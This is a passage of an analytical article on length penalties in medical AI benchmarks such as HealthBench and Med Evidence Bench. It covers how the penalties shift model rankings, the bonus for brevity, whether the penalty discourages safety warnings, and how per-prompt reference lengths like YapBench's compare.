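The penalty didn't change the rankings for laboratory reports. For the standardised scenarios, the rankings before and after the penalty correlate at 0.93. Doubao fell from second to fourth, Kimi rose from fourth to second, and two pairs of adjacent models swapped places. With both types of task combined, Doubao fell from fourth to seventh.

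As on HealthBench Professional, most of the ranking stayed the same because the scores were far apart. The ten models span 0.26 points on the laboratory reports, whereas the difference in length between the longest and shortest average answers accounts for about 0.07. Baichuan-M4 also keeps its lead on the standardised scenarios, where the next model is 0.2 points behind. But a single penalty doesn't reflect the difference between the two models used to estimate it. On the standardised scenarios, DeepSeek gained almost twice as much per character as Qwen. With a penalty based on DeepSeek alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would also overtake Doubao. The researchers therefore treat the adjusted scores as a sensitivity analysis and don't claim that the adjustment removes the influence of length.

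### The reference point and the bonus for brevity

Moving the 2,000-character reference point, which looks arbitrary, wouldn't change OpenAI's rankings. With a reference point of 1,000 characters, every model would lose another 5.98 points on HealthBench, so the gaps between them would stay the same. The reference point affects only how the adjusted score compares with the raw one.

If long answers were penalized but short ones earned no bonus, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall from a tie for second to fifth on HealthBench, based on the average lengths above. Sol's high rank therefore depends on assuming that short answers should gain points, as well as that long ones should lose them.

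The bonus can give points to very short answers that contain nothing useful. A 200-character refusal is 1,800 characters under the reference point, so it would gain 14.1 points on HealthBench Hard. If it neither met nor broke any criterion, its adjusted score would be 14.1, about two fifths of GPT-5's 34.7, the highest score among the eight OpenAI models on that subset. In Med Evidence Bench, an empty reply to a laboratory report would score about 0.10, more than half of Spark X2's average, unless the lack of a reply counted as a safety-critical error, such as leaving out a required calculation.

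The example of a model that says nothing shows that a straight line fitted to answers of ordinary length can't be trusted for much shorter ones, although no sensible developer would build such a model and many rubrics penalize empty answers. The line may also be wrong for very long answers. If HealthBench scores level off with length, as GPT-5's did in *ProfBench*, the 13.3 points that GPT-5.1 loses are more than it gained from its length.

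### Would the penalty discourage a necessary warning?

A penalty per character gives a model that maximises its expected score a reason to omit a warning only when the rubric is unlikely to reward it. Suppose a conversation's positive criteria add up to 40 points, and the model could include a 200-character warning about a drug interaction. The HealthBench Professional penalty deducts 0.6 points out of 100 for those characters. If the rubric awards the warning 5 of the 40 points, the answer gains 12.5 points out of 100. The model should therefore include the warning whenever the chance that the rubric rewards it exceeds about 5%. On HealthBench Hard, which has a higher penalty, the threshold is about 13%.

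The penalty is too small to discourage a warning that a physician would probably expect, but it does discourage warnings about rare dangers, which are even less likely to earn credit. A physician might be grateful for such a warning, but if it isn't on the rubric, including it can only lower the penalized score, while the raw score would stay the same.

*MDIA* (2026) describes a system that its developers designed with the penalty in mind. It answers clinical questions in several stages, including drafting and checking. On the 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional, answers of 2,000–3,000 characters had a mean rubric score of 0.68, and answers of 4,000–5,000 characters had 0.71. Answers below 2,000 characters scored 0.47 because they left out content the rubrics required. If these are scores before the penalty, the deduction at the midpoint of each range lowers 0.68 to about 0.67 and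 0.71 to about 0.64, so the 2,000–3,000 range scores higher. The bonus for answers below 2,000 characters is far too small to raise them to the level of the other two groups. Those answers may also belong to harder questions, since nobody assigned the lengths at random.

The developers then told the system to aim for 2,000–3,000 characters. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272. Cutting that much text reduces the penalty by 4.7 points out of 100, but the score rose by only 1.1. If both figures include the penalty, the shorter answers lost about 3.6 points on the rubrics, so the adjusted score rose even though the answers gave clinicians less of what physicians had asked for.

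OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in the prompts it gives to its models. Its published scores therefore reflect the models' default answer length, while *MDIA*'s reflect a system that has been adjusted to the penalty. Any developer can make this adjustment with a one-line instruction, much as a tester does with a word limit.

### What a reader's time is worth

The case for the penalty is strongest where time is short. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.1's average answer was 1,635 characters longer than Sol's, yet Sol's answers scored higher. At six characters per word and 240 words per minute, a clinician would need more than an extra minute to read GPT-5.1's answer. Raw rubric scores don't account for that time, but a fixed penalty does. Anyone with the raw score and average length can recalculate the penalized score or try a different penalty rate. The results of a regression on pairwise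 verdicts can't be recalculated so easily, and like the penalty, the regression can remove credit for real content.

But OpenAI's penalties reflect how many points extra text tends to earn, not how long it takes to read. Reading 500 characters takes equally long on every test, yet the penalty for them is 3.92 points on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. The Consensus penalty is smaller because there are few points left to earn on that test. A hospital that wanted to penalize answers for the time doctors spend reading them would have to decide for itself how many points a minute is worth.

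A single reference point also doesn't account for how much length a question requires. Suppose 600 characters would fully answer a question about a dose, and a good summary of a complicated admission needs 3,500. A model that answers the dose question in 1,500 characters has written more than twice what was needed, yet it gains 1.5 points on HealthBench Professional. A model that writes the summary in exactly 3,500 characters loses 4.4. When every model answers the same questions, the required length changes all their scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their order. The penalty is unfair to a model that includes necessary detail that others omit and gets too little credit for it on the rubric.

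YapBench, the benchmark introduced in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gives each prompt its own reference point, a short but sufficient answer, and counts the characters by which a model's reply exceeds it. By that measure, the reply about the dose would be 900 characters too long and the summary would have no excess. However, YapBench uses simple requests for which a brief reply is best, and it doesn't measure whether a longer reply is more complete. To use the same method on HealthBench Professional, physicians would have to write the shortest safe answer to each of the 525 conversations and agree on which warnings that answer could omit.
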